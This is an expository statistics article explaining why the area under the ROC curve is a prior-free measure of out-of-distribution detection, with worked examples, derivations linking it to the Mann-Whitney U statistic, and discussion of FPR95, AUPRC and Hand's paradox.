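# The area under the ROC curve as a prior-free measure of out-of-distribution detection

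## Scores, thresholds and error rates in out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning model has received an input unlike its training data. A trained classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even when the input belongs to none of them. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier and computes a score for each input. A high score is a reason to discard the classifier's answer or ask a person to check the input.

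Researchers usually compare detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve (AUC, often written AUROC). The area runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the scores separate in-distribution inputs from OOD inputs. Computing it doesn't require choosing a cut-off or knowing how common OOD inputs will be once the model is in use. Statisticians call that frequency the class prior, which is why the measure is described as "prior-free".

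### A stroke scan in an Alzheimer's classifier

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) provides three medical benchmarks, one of which uses a classifier trained on magnetic resonance images of the brain to distinguish people with normal cognition from people with Alzheimer's disease. If the classifier is given a scan of someone who has had a stroke, it still returns one of those two answers, though neither fits, and the output may give the doctor no sign of the problem. The stroke scan is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, while a new scan of the kind used in training is an in-distribution (ID) input. The benchmark's other OOD inputs include scans of brains with large tumours and scans of hearts and abdomens, which differ much more from the training images.

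Whoever sets up the test partly decides which inputs count as ID. For example, a different scanner setting changes how a brain looks in an image, but the labels "healthy" and "diseased" still apply. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark for image classifiers, count such images as ID because a blurry photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog. Gutbrod and colleagues prefer to test whether a detector can catch them, because in medicine a subtle change in the images can undermine a diagnosis. The definitions below work under either choice, since they need only a distribution D_I of ID inputs, a distribution D_O of OOD inputs, and a decision about which inputs belong to which.

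### From an input to a score

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, built a detector out of something every neural classifier already computes. The network produces one raw output per class, its logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability. It tends to be lower for OOD inputs than for inputs the classifier gets right, so its negative can serve as a score that rises as inputs get stranger:

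s(x) = −max_y p(y | x).

A popular alternative is the energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, compute from the same logits f_1(x), …, f_K(x). In its simplest form it is

s(x) = −log Σ_i exp f_i(x).

The maximum softmax probability and the energy can disagree because the softmax discards the overall size of the logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 5. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, birds and trucks. The maximum softmax probability was 1.0 for one CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, which belongs to none of the ten classes. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11. This single pair of images was chosen to illustrate the difference and isn't evidence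 of how the scores compare in general.

An energy score of −7.11 has no meaning on its own, because energy is not a probability and has no natural zero. This hardly matters for detection, which only requires comparing the score with a threshold.

### Thresholds and the two error rates

A detector flags x as OOD when its score s(x) is at or above the threshold t, and accepts it as ID otherwise. Zhang and colleagues define a detector this way, as do Wang, Qiu and Huang (2026) in *What Information Matters?*, which uses energy to detect unfamiliar nodes in graphs such as social networks.

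Flagging is the alarm, so OOD is the positive class, much as a positive medical test is the one that finds the disease. Two rates then describe the detector at a given threshold:

- The true-positive rate, TPR(t), is the probability that s(x) ≥ t when x comes from D_O. It is the share of OOD inputs flagged.
- The false-positive rate, FPR(t), is the probability that s(x) ≥ t when x comes from D_I. It is the share of ID inputs flagged, in other words the rate of false alarms among familiar inputs.

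The detector misses the remaining 1 − TPR of the OOD inputs.

Lowering the threshold t can only add to the set of flagged inputs, so TPR and FPR either rise or stay the same. The ROC curve plots TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis for every threshold. It runs from (0, 0), where the detector flags nothing, to (1, 1), where it flags everything. If the scores carry no information about which distribution an input came from, the two rates are equal at every threshold, so the curve is the diagonal and the area under it is 0.5. If every OOD input scores higher than every ID input, the curve goes straight up the left side and then along the top, and the area is 1.

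### A detector with nine inputs

A small example makes the bookkeeping visible. Suppose a test set has five ID inputs and four OOD inputs, and a detector produces these scores:

- ID: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7
- OOD: 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9

The detector is decent but not perfect. One ID input scores 0.7, higher than two of the OOD inputs, and one input from each group scores exactly 0.5. We lower the threshold from above 0.9, stopping at each score that occurs, and count the inputs the rule flags.

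| Threshold t | OOD inputs flagged | ID inputs flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives the ROC curve for this test set. Most of its steps go either up, when the threshold reaches an OOD input, or to the right, when it reaches an ID input. At t = 0.5 the threshold reaches one of each at once, so the line slants.

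The area under the curve is a sum of trapezoids, one for each stretch on which FPR increases. This is the usual method in practice too, as Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, note. The width of each trapezoid is the change in FPR and its height is the average of the TPR at the two ends:

- FPR from 0 to 0.2, with TPR at 0.50 throughout: 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.100
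- FPR from 0.2 to 0.4, with TPR rising from 0.50 to 0.75: 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.125
- FPR from 0.4 to 1, with TPR at 1 throughout: 0.6 × 1 = 0.600

The total area is 0.825. The vertical steps add no area because they have no width. This total is also the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input, with a tie counting as one half.

### The OOD share and the risk of a decision

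A hospital has to run its detector at one threshold, and it will care about how often the thing goes wrong and what each mistake costs. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, set this up as follows. The inputs that arrive in use are a mixture. A fraction π of them comes from D_O and the remaining 1 − π from D_I. Call π the OOD share. A loss function puts a price on each wrong decision and charges nothing for a right one. Let R_in be the average loss on ID inputs and R_out the average loss on OOD inputs. The risk of the decision rule is its expected loss over the mixture:

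R = (1 − π) R_in + π R_out.

In the setting of Fang and colleagues, the rule has to classify as well as detect, so R_in includes both healthy brains labelled as Alzheimer's and healthy brains flagged as out-of-distribution. For a detector that does not classify, with a loss of 1 per mistake, R_in is the FPR and R_out is 1 − TPR.

At t = 0.5, the nine-input detector has an FPR of 0.4 and misses a quarter of the OOD inputs, so its risk is 0.4(1 − π) + 0.25π. This is 0.385 if one arriving input in ten is OOD and 0.325 if half are. The test set cannot be used to estimate π, because whoever built it chose to include four OOD inputs among the nine, and a clinic may see a very different mix. The training data cannot be used either, because they contain no OOD inputs. Fang and colleagues count not knowing π among the core difficulties of the subject. TPR and FPR do not depend on π, because each is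 calculated from one distribution only.

### How the area became the usual measure

Hendrycks and Gimpel chose the AUC because it avoids two problems with other measures. Accuracy is the share of all a detector's decisions that are right, so when one class is far more common than the other, a detector can reach high accuracy by guessing the common class every time. Grading at a fixed threshold requires someone to decide first how many false alarms to accept for each correct detection.

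One of their results shows that a score can be badly wrong as a degree of confidence and still give a high AUC. They fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its maximum softmax probability averaged 91%, far too high for inputs that contain no digit. Yet the same probability separated noise from real digits with an AUC of 0.90, because the real digits mostly got even higher probabilities and the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. In a footnote, they also offered a rough scale for grading AUC values, which they called "debatable, imprecise". On that scale, 0.9 and above is excellent and 0.8 to 0.9 is good. The nine-input detector would therefore be good, though a grade based on nine inputs means little.

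Other researchers followed them, and by 2023 Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, who were criticising the practice, could find no work on OOD detection that omitted the AUC. Zhang and colleagues ranked dozens of methods by AUC and moved the other measures to an online table.

The area under the ROC curve is still the standard measure of OOD detection. Gutbrod and colleagues (2025) used it as the primary measure for 24 detection methods on 14 medical datasets. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) calls it "the standard metric" for OOD detection, though the paper mainly argues that success at OOD detection is poor evidence that a method has measured a model's ignorance correctly. Newer branches of the subject also use it. Wang and colleagues report it for graphs, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) reports it for reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial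 and error.

Most papers report two other figures alongside the AUROC, and both can mislead readers. One is the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate (TPR) of 95%, or FPR95. The other is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC, or AUPR), where recall is the TPR and precision is the share of flagged inputs that are positive.

### Which class is positive

Everything above treats OOD as the positive class and a high score as a sign of OOD. Much of the literature does the reverse. Liu and colleagues flip the sign of the energy so that ID inputs score higher, and count ID as positive. ID is also the positive class in two surveys of the field, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) and *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), and in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). *OpenOOD* (2022), the first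 version of the OpenOOD benchmark, treated ID as positive, but its successor a year later treated OOD as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported results both ways in the founding paper. Zhang and colleagues cite them as the precedent for treating OOD as positive, whereas Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list them among those who treat ID as positive.

The choice of positive class does not affect the AUC, provided that the sign of the score changes along with the labels. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain that if S and E are the scores of a random input from each class, then P(S > E) = P(−E > −S). On the graph, changing both moves each point (FPR, TPR) to (1 − TPR, 1 − FPR). This is a reflection in the diagonal from the top left corner to the bottom right, so it preserves area. The nine-input detector has an AUC of 0.825 under either convention. Swapping the labels without changing the sign gives 1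 − 0.825 = 0.175, an error that is easy to notice.

FPR95 does change with the choice of positive class, and its value doesn't show which class was used. With ID as the positive class, it is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. This is the more common meaning in OOD papers. With OOD as positive, it is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags when it flags 95% of OOD inputs. *OOD-RL-Bench* uses this version. With only nine inputs, 95% of a class means all of it. Accepting all five ID inputs requires a threshold above 0.7, which also accepts the OOD inputs at 0.4 and 0.5, so the first version gives 0.5. Flagging all four OOD inputs requires a threshold no higher than 0.4, which also flags the ID inputs at 0.5 and 0.7, so the second version gives 0.4. The gap can be much wider. For one detector that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated,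 with an AUC of 84.68%, the two versions were 46.34% and 80.14%.

Knowing which class a paper calls positive is not always enough to interpret its FPR95. Gutbrod and colleagues call OOD the positive class but set the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs are accepted. Taken literally, their FPR95 would be the share of ID inputs flagged as OOD, which is 5% for every detector, so they presumably mean the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID.

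AUPRC also depends on which class is treated as positive. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on photographs of scenes, the AUC was 95%. The AUPRC was 89% with ID as positive and 97% with OOD as positive. Part of that gap arises because only about a third of the test images were ID. A detector that scored at random would have had an AUPRC of about 33% with ID as positive and 67% with OOD as positive.

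## Why the area depends only on two marginal distributions

TPR depends only on OOD inputs and FPR only on ID inputs, so the area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not depend on the proportion of the two groups. For example, Su, Yuan and Zhu (2013) showed in *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* that a medical test that gives random results has an AUC of one half, whatever share of the patients has the disease.

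### From an area to a pair of inputs

Let X_I be an input drawn from D_I and X_O an input drawn independently from D_O. Their scores have densities f_I and f_O, and cumulative distribution functions F_I and F_O, where F_I(t) is the probability that an ID input scores t or less. Suppose for now that the scores are continuous, so that two inputs have no chance of scoring exactly the same. Then

TPR(t) = P(s(X_O) ≥ t) = 1 − F_O(t)

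FPR(t) = P(s(X_I) ≥ t) = 1 − F_I(t).

As with the trapezoids earlier, the area is a sum of strips as tall as the TPR and as wide as the change in FPR, only now the strips are very thin. When the threshold falls from t to t − dt, the detector starts to flag the ID inputs whose scores lie in that small gap. They make up a share f_I(t) dt of all ID inputs, and this is the width of the strip. Adding up the strips gives

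AUC = ∫ TPR(t) f_I(t) dt = ∫ P(s(X_O) > t) f_I(t) dt.

Now read t as the score of a random ID input. Because the two inputs are independent, learning that s(X_I) = t doesn't change the distribution of s(X_O). So P(s(X_O) > t) is the chance that the OOD input scores higher, given that the ID input scored t. The integral averages this chance over all the scores an ID input can have, which leaves

AUC = P(s(X_O) > s(X_I)).

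*On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) proves the same identity and writes the area as an integral over OOD scores, ∫ f_O(t) F_I(t) dt. This is the share of ID inputs that score below an OOD input, averaged over all OOD inputs. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang et al., 2024) expresses the area as one minus the average FPR when the thresholds are the scores of random OOD inputs.

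The detector with nine inputs illustrates the averaging. Two of the four OOD inputs score above the ID input at 0.7, a fraction of 0.5. Two also score above the ID input at 0.5 and one ties with it, which counts as half, so the fraction is 2.5 out of 4, or 0.625. All four score above each of the other three ID inputs. The average of 0.5, 0.625, 1, 1 and 1 is 0.825, the area found earlier from trapezoids. The two calculations agree because each ID input accounts for one fifth of the horizontal axis, and its fraction is the average height of the curve over that fifth.

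For a continuous example, let ID scores be uniform on [0, 1] and let OOD scores have density 2t on the same interval, so high scores are more common among OOD inputs. Then F_I(t) = t and F_O(t) = t². An FPR of u requires a threshold of 1 − u, which gives a TPR of 1 − (1 − u)², and the area under this ROC curve is 2/3. The pair probability is ∫ (1 − t²) dt from 0 to 1, which is also 2/3.

Fang and colleagues do without the curve and define the AUC as an average over pairs from the start. They use a function that is higher for ID inputs. With the sign reversed, their definition is

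AUC(s; D_I, D_O) = E_{x∼D_I} E_{x′∼D_O} [ 1{s(x′) > s(x)} + ½ · 1{s(x′) = s(x)} ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. The second term gives half credit for a tie, so the definition also covers scores that are not continuous.

They first write the AUC as a function of D_XY, the joint distribution of all inputs met in use and their labels. They then note that its value depends only on the marginal distributions D_I and D_O, and drop D_XY from the notation. A marginal distribution describes one variable without its relation to any other. Using only the marginals here removes the OOD share π, the class labels of the ID inputs, and any pairing between particular ID and OOD inputs.

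### The OOD share and the class labels

The OOD share disappears through a division. Sameni starts from the joint distribution of scores and classes, takes the part that belongs to one class, and divides it by the frequency of that class. If OOD inputs become twice as common, the OOD part of the joint distribution doubles and so does π, and f_O stays as it was. Precision has no such division. It equals π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR), so a change in π moves it even when both rates stay the same. McDermott and colleagues set the two areas side by side in a form that makes the contrast plain. With t the score of a random OOD input,

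AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) E[FPR(t) / P(s > t)].

In the second formula, π appears explicitly in the factor 1 − π and implicitly in P(s > t), the share of all inputs that score above t.

This argument assumes that D_I and D_O stay fixed when π changes, but in practice they may not. If the hospital with the Alzheimer's classifier opens a stroke unit, a larger share of the scans that reach the detector will be OOD. D_O will also change, because more of the OOD scans will show strokes, so the AUC may change too.

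Fang and colleagues describe ID data by a joint distribution of inputs and labels, in this case brain scans and their diagnoses, but the AUC is an average over pairs of scans and does not use the diagnoses. Swapping the diagnoses "healthy" and "Alzheimer's" throughout the test set would not change the AUC. Labels usually influence the score itself, because the classifier behind it was trained on labelled scans, but once the score is fixed, the evaluation does not use them.

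### A corrupted image and its original

Pairing takes more explaining, because the phrase "a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input" is easy to misread. Suppose a researcher makes an OOD set by blurring the images of the ID test set. Every OOD image then has an original. Three such images might score as follows:

| Image | Score of the original | Score of the blurred version |
|---|---|---|
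| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1 |

Blurring raised the score of two images out of three, but the AUC is 0.5, not about 0.67, because the originals and the blurred versions both score 1, 2 and 3, so their marginal distributions are identical. Among the nine possible pairs of a blurred image and an original, the blurred image scores higher in three, lower in three and the same in three.

The right figure for judging the detector is 0.5. In use, a blurred image arrives without its original, and the detector compares its score with one threshold used for all images. At any threshold, this detector flags as many originals as blurred versions, so a flag gives no information about whether an image is blurred. The figure of two thirds shows that blurring an image tends to raise its score, which might interest someone studying how the score works.

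Statisticians call this discrepancy Hand's paradox, after David Hand, who described it in 1992 for medical treatments. A random treated patient may be more likely than not to do better than a random untreated patient, even though most patients would do better without the treatment. Greenland, Fay and colleagues discussed the paradox in *On Causal Inferences for Personalized Medicine* (2020) to correct a widely downloaded 2016 article by Demidenko. Demidenko recommended using the probability that a random treated person has a higher outcome than a random untreated one, and interpreted it as "the proportion of patients who get worse after the treatment". Greenland and colleagues note that this probability is the area under the ROC curve when the task is to tell two groups apart.

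In one of Demidenko's examples, patients on a weight-loss drug ended up one pound lighter on average than those on placebo. The probability that a randomly chosen patient on the drug weighed more than one on placebo was 0.486. Greenland and colleagues point out that the drug could have produced this result by taking exactly one pound off everybody who took it, in which case nobody would have got worse. Body weight varies so much between people that a treated person will often be heavier than an untreated one, even if the drug helped everyone who took it.

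They also constructed three joint distributions from the same two marginals, without ties. In the language of detection, let the ID scores be 2, 4 and 6 and the OOD scores 1, 3 and 5, all equally likely. The OOD score is higher in three of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 1/3. If each OOD input has a twin among the ID inputs, the share of twins in which the OOD input scores higher depends on who is matched with whom:

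- If the scores of twins are independent, the share is 1/3, the same as the AUC.
- If the twins are (2, 1), (4, 3) and (6, 5), with the ID score first, the share is 0.
- If the twins are (2, 3), (4, 5) and (6, 1), the share is 2/3.

The ROC curve does limit how far the AUC can differ from the share of twins in which the blurred image scores higher than its original. At any threshold, a share TPR of the blurred images and a share FPR of the originals score at or above it. In at least TPR − FPR of the twins, the blurred image therefore scores at or above the threshold and its original scores below it. The share of twins in which the blurred image scores higher is thus at least the largest vertical gap between the ROC curve and the diagonal. For normally distributed scores with equal variance, an AUC of 0.80 corresponds to a gap of about 0.45, so a detector with that AUC could give more than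 half of the blurred images a lower score than their own originals. The gap reaches one half at an AUC of 0.83. This agrees with a result that Greenland and colleagues take from work by Fay and others in 2018: under these assumptions, the two probabilities can fall on opposite sides of one half whenever the AUC lies between 0.170 and 0.830.

Real pairings are probably less extreme. An image that scores high when clean will probably score high when blurred, just as a heavy patient tends to stay heavy on either treatment. But a strong positive correlation also makes the two numbers differ, in the opposite direction. If blurring adds a tiny amount to every score, it raises the score in 100% of twins while the AUC stays close to 0.5.

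In an ordinary medical trial, each patient receives either the treatment or the placebo, so nobody observes the outcome under both. Even and Josse (2025), in *Rethinking the Win Ratio*, a study of methods that compare trial patients in pairs, stress that the trial data therefore cannot determine the probability that a given patient does better with treatment. Detection mostly avoids this difficulty. A researcher who blurs images has both scores for every image and can report both numbers. A stroke scan, however, has no ID counterpart, so only comparisons between unrelated inputs are possible.

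### Why two separate samples are enough

The AUC does not depend on how ID and OOD inputs are paired, so F_I and F_O can each be estimated from a separate sample. The estimate of F_I(t) is the share of ID test inputs that score t or less, and F_O(t) is estimated the same way from the OOD test inputs. *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals*, which compares two treatment groups whose outcomes may differ in spread, writes the pair probability as an integral of one distribution function against the other and estimates it by replacing both functions with their sample versions. For an OOD detector, this estimate is the share of all OOD–ID pairs in the test data in which the OOD input scores higher, plus half the share of ties.

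Nothing here requires samples of equal size or any correspondence between their members. A laboratory can score its ID test set once and set the same list of scores against stroke scans, tumour scans and abdominal scans in turn. Each pair of test inputs has an expected value equal to the AUC, and so does the average over all pairs, even though many pairs share an input. (The sharing does affect how precise the average is.)

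However, it is essential to use all the pairs. Even and Josse simulated a randomised trial and analysed it in two ways, which led to opposite recommendations. The first method compared every treated patient with every untreated one, which estimates the population-level probability, the counterpart of the AUC. The second compared each patient only with the most similar patient in the other group, which estimates a probability among patients with similar characteristics. Comparing each OOD image only with the most similar ID image would likewise measure something other than the AUC, though the result might still be useful.

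### Rescaling the score

Each term in the pair average depends on which of two scores is larger, not on how much larger it is. Replacing every score s(x) with φ(s(x)), where φ is a strictly increasing function such as the exponential, therefore leaves the AUC unchanged, because φ(a) > φ(b) exactly when a > b. The whole ROC curve is also unchanged, because a threshold of φ(t) on the new scale flags the same inputs as a threshold of t on the old one. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) lists this invariance among the key properties of ROC analysis and concludes that the curve and its area measure "potential" predictive ability.

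Sameni's treatment makes the same point through a single function. Let G(u) be the share of OOD inputs that score below the threshold under which a share u of ID inputs lies, or G(u) = F_O(F_I⁻¹(u)). Then

AUC = 1 − ∫ G(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

Both u and G(u) are shares, so neither depends on the units of the score. In the example with evenly spread ID scores, G(u) = u² and the AUC is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The area depends on the two score distributions only through G, and many different pairs of distributions have the same G.

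This is why the AUC can fairly compare the energy score with a probability. A logistic function would map energies such as −11.19 and −7.11 into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the AUC. But a cut-off chosen on the old scale would no longer work. As Sameni observes, two classifiers can have identical ROC curves and different accuracies.

The same function has to apply to every input, and some adjustments that look like rescaling fail this condition. For example, a common remedy for overconfident classifiers is to divide all the logits by a constant, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. Suppose one input has class probabilities 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24, and another has 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The first has the higher maximum. At a temperature of 2, the maxima become about 0.42 and 0.47, so the second is now higher. The new maximum depends on all the probabilities, not just the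 old maximum, so the order of inputs can change, which can change the AUC.

### Mixing several kinds of OOD input

Although the AUC doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are, it does depend on which OOD inputs they are. Let a share α of the OOD inputs come from D_O and the rest from another distribution D′_O. A random OOD input then comes from the first with probability α, so for a fixed score s

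AUC(s; D_I, αD_O + (1 − α)D′_O) = α AUC(s; D_I, D_O) + (1 − α) AUC(s; D_I, D′_O).

Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.60 on stroke scans, which resemble the training images, and 0.98 on abdominal scans, which don't. Its AUC is 0.942 if stroke scans make up 10% of the OOD set and abdominal scans the rest, but 0.638 if stroke scans make up 90%. The detector and the ID data haven't changed, and the OOD share of the test set could be the same in both cases. "Prior-free" therefore means only that the AUC doesn't depend on π. It still depends on the proportions within the OOD group, which are also a kind of prior and are chosen by whoever assembles the benchmark.

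The same rule holds for D_I. If the ID inputs are a mixture of healthy and Alzheimer's brains, the AUC is the weighted average of the AUCs for the two groups. The rule also applies to an ID test set contaminated with OOD inputs, because that set is a mixture too. If both the ID and OOD inputs are mixtures, the AUC is a weighted average over every pairing of an ID group with an OOD group. A researcher who knows the AUC for each pair can calculate the overall AUC for any proportions without running the detector again.

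The AUC is guaranteed to be linear in the OOD distribution only if the score stays fixed. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and D_I is uniform. One OOD distribution has density 2x, which favors large inputs, and another has density 2(1 − x), which favors small ones. The score s(x) = x has an AUC of 2/3 on the first and 1/3 on the second, and s(x) = −x has the reverse. Either score gets 0.5 on an equal mixture of the two, as the formula predicts. But the best AUC on each distribution separately is 2/3, while no score can exceed 0.5 on the mixture, because the mixture is uniform and therefore identical to D_I.

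### The score with the largest area

If both distributions were known, what would be the best score? Let p_I(x) and p_O(x) be the densities of the inputs themselves under D_I and D_O. The answer is the likelihood ratio

s*(x) = p_O(x) / p_I(x),

which is large where OOD inputs are common relative to ID inputs. The reason is a result on hypothesis testing that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. Paplhám and colleagues apply it to OOD detection: at every false-positive rate, thresholding the likelihood ratio gives the largest possible true-positive rate.

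One can think of the FPR as a budget. Flagging a small region of the input space uses up some of the budget in proportion to p_I and catches OOD inputs in proportion to p_O. The sensible course is to flag the regions with the best return first, in order of p_O/p_I. More formally, let A be the set of inputs with p_O(x) > k·p_I(x) for some positive number k, and let B be any other set of inputs whose FPR is no higher. Inputs in A but not in B have p_O greater than k·p_I, and inputs in B but not in A do not. Adding up the difference over both groups gives

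TPR(A) − TPR(B) ≥ k [FPR(A) − FPR(B)] ≥ 0.

So no rule with the same budget catches more OOD inputs than A. As k falls from very large values towards zero, the sets A trace out the ROC curve of the likelihood ratio. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* states that this curve is nowhere below the curve of any other score. Its area is therefore also the largest.

*Feature Cross Search via Submodular Optimization* (2021) reaches the same conclusion from pairs, without the ROC curve. Suppose that one of two inputs a and b is ID and the other is OOD. The case in which a is OOD has weight p_O(a)p_I(b), and the opposite case has weight p_O(b)p_I(a). The pair adds the most to the area when the score ranks higher the input that is OOD in the case with the larger weight. The first weight is larger exactly when a has the larger likelihood ratio, so ranking by that ratio is optimal for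 every pair at once. If the weights are equal, either order or a tie adds the same amount.

By the invariance to rescaling, any strictly increasing function of the likelihood ratio is equally good. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) makes use of this to show that the conditional probability of the positive class maximises the AUC. In OOD detection that is the probability that an input x is OOD,

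P(OOD | x) = π p_O(x) / (π p_O(x) + (1 − π) p_I(x)).

The probability changes with π, but for any π strictly between 0 and 1 it rises with p_O/p_I, so the ranking of inputs stays the same. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs would therefore still have the best possible AUC in a clinic where one scan in a thousand is OOD. The OOD share would matter only for choosing the threshold.

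Paplhám and colleagues emphasise that the optimal score, the likelihood ratio, also depends only on the input densities, and not on how the labels are distributed given the input or on the classifier's loss. A classifier's uncertainty is a different quantity, and it can be high for a familiar kind of brain scan if the scan lies on the border between healthy and diseased. A score based on this uncertainty may still do well in practice, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it comes near the maximum area.

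A more obvious obstacle is that p_O is unknown when the detector is built. One workaround is to estimate p_I alone and use 1/p_I(x) as the score, which flags inputs where p_I is low. This score ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio if p_O is constant over the input space, but can fail badly otherwise. In the example with inputs between 0 and 1, p_I is constant, so every input gets the same score and the AUC is 0.5. If the OOD distribution has density 2x, the likelihood ratio is also 2x, and using it as the score gives an AUC of 2/3.

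## The area as a Mann-Whitney rank statistic

For a test set of m OOD inputs and n ID inputs, the estimated AUC is the share of the mn pairs in which the OOD input scores higher, with ties counting half. Statisticians had worked out much of the theory of this statistic by 1947 to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. Their work provides a quick way to calculate the AUC, and later authors used it to estimate the AUC's error.

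### Counting pairs and adding ranks

Call the OOD scores a_1, …, a_m and the ID scores b_1, …, b_n. The Mann-Whitney statistic is

U = Σ_j Σ_k [ 1{a_j > b_k} + ½ · 1{a_j = b_k} ].

Every pair contributes 1, ½ or 0, so U lies between 0 and mn, and

AUC = U/(mn).

This is also the trapezoid area under the test set's ROC curve, because each ID input accounts for a strip of width 1/n, as in the running example.

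Ranks give the same number with less work. Pool all N = m + n scores and rank them from 1 for the lowest to N for the highest. If no scores are equal, the rank of an OOD input is the number of ID inputs below it plus the number of OOD inputs at or below it, counting itself. Now add the ranks of all the OOD inputs and call the sum R. The ID inputs contribute U in total. The OOD inputs contribute 1 for the lowest of them, 2 for the next and so on up to m, which makes m(m + 1)/2. So

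U = R − m(m + 1)/2.

The formula also holds with ties if each tied input receives the average of the ranks the tied inputs occupy. In the running example, the two scores of 0.5 occupy ranks 5 and 6, so each gets rank 5.5. The OOD inputs have ranks 4, 5.5, 8 and 9, which sum to 26.5. Subtracting 4 × 5/2 = 10 gives U = 16.5, and dividing by 20 gives 0.825, the area found earlier.

Starting from the ID ranks instead gives 18.5 − 15 = 3.5, the number of pairs in which the ID input scores higher. The two counts always add up to mn. Some statistical software returns the smaller count, whichever group it belongs to, so a researcher who divides the output by mn may get 0.175 for this detector. Always taking the larger count would make a detector that ranks inputs backwards appear to work.

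### Computing the area by sorting

With 10,000 inputs of each kind there are 100 million pairs to compare. Sorting the pooled scores takes on the order of N log N steps, or roughly 300,000 here. Tatti (2021), in *Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time*, gives an algorithm that doesn't even need to write down the ranks:

1. Sort the distinct scores from lowest to highest, and set U = 0 and h = 0.
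2. At each score, count the OOD inputs (w_O) and the ID inputs (w_I) that have it.
3. Add w_O(h + w_I/2) to U, then add w_I to h.
4. After the highest score, divide U by mn.

The variable h counts the ID inputs passed so far, so each OOD input adds 1 to U for every ID input with a lower score and 0.5 for every ID input with the same score. In the running example, h is 3 at the first OOD input, which scores 0.4, so that input adds 3. The OOD input tied at 0.5 adds 3.5, and those at 0.8 and 0.9 add 5 each, for a total of 16.5.

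Tatti's motivating case is a classifier that monitors the event logs of an IT system for abnormal behaviour. New events keep arriving, and the evaluation should cover only recent ones. Each new ID input adds to U the number of OOD inputs that score higher, plus half the number that tie with it. If the nine-input detector gives a new ID input a score of 0.6, two OOD inputs score higher, so U rises to 18.5 and the AUC becomes 18.5/24, or about 0.77. Tatti keeps the scores in a balanced search tree, so finding each count takes about log N steps and updating the AUC doesn't require another pass through the data. Someone must still establish whether each new input was ID or OOD before it can be counted.

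### From a chemist's shortcut to the ROC curve

Frank Wilcoxon was an industrial chemist who wanted a fast approximate test for experiments that compare two treatments. In *Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods*, Wilcoxon (1945, reprinted 1992) replaced the measurements with their ranks and added up the ranks in each group. *The Two-sample Rank-sum Test*, a history of the test by Berry, Mielke and Johnston (2012), gives the paper's length as three pages. Wilcoxon's paper covered only groups of equal size, and its table for unpaired groups ran from five to ten measurements per group.

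Mann and Whitney (1947), in *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger*, acknowledged Wilcoxon's test and proposed the equivalent count U, which also works for groups of unequal size. To find its distribution, they built up the number of possible orderings one input at a time. In terms of detection, consider the highest score in the pooled list. If it belongs to an OOD input, that input wins all n of its pairs, and removing it leaves m − 1 OOD inputs with a count of U − n. If it belongs to an ID input, removing it leaves the count unchanged. Writing c(m, n, U) for the number of orderings with a given count,

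c(m, n, U) = c(m − 1, n, U − n) + c(m, n − 1, U).

Mann and Whitney used this rule to compute tables for groups of up to eight, at which size the distribution was already almost normal. They also proved that it approaches a normal distribution as both groups grow.

Berry and colleagues found that six researchers or pairs of researchers independently invented versions of the test between 1945 and 1952. One was the psychologist Leon Festinger, whose 1946 version already allowed groups of unequal size. Mann and Whitney were apparently unaware of his version.

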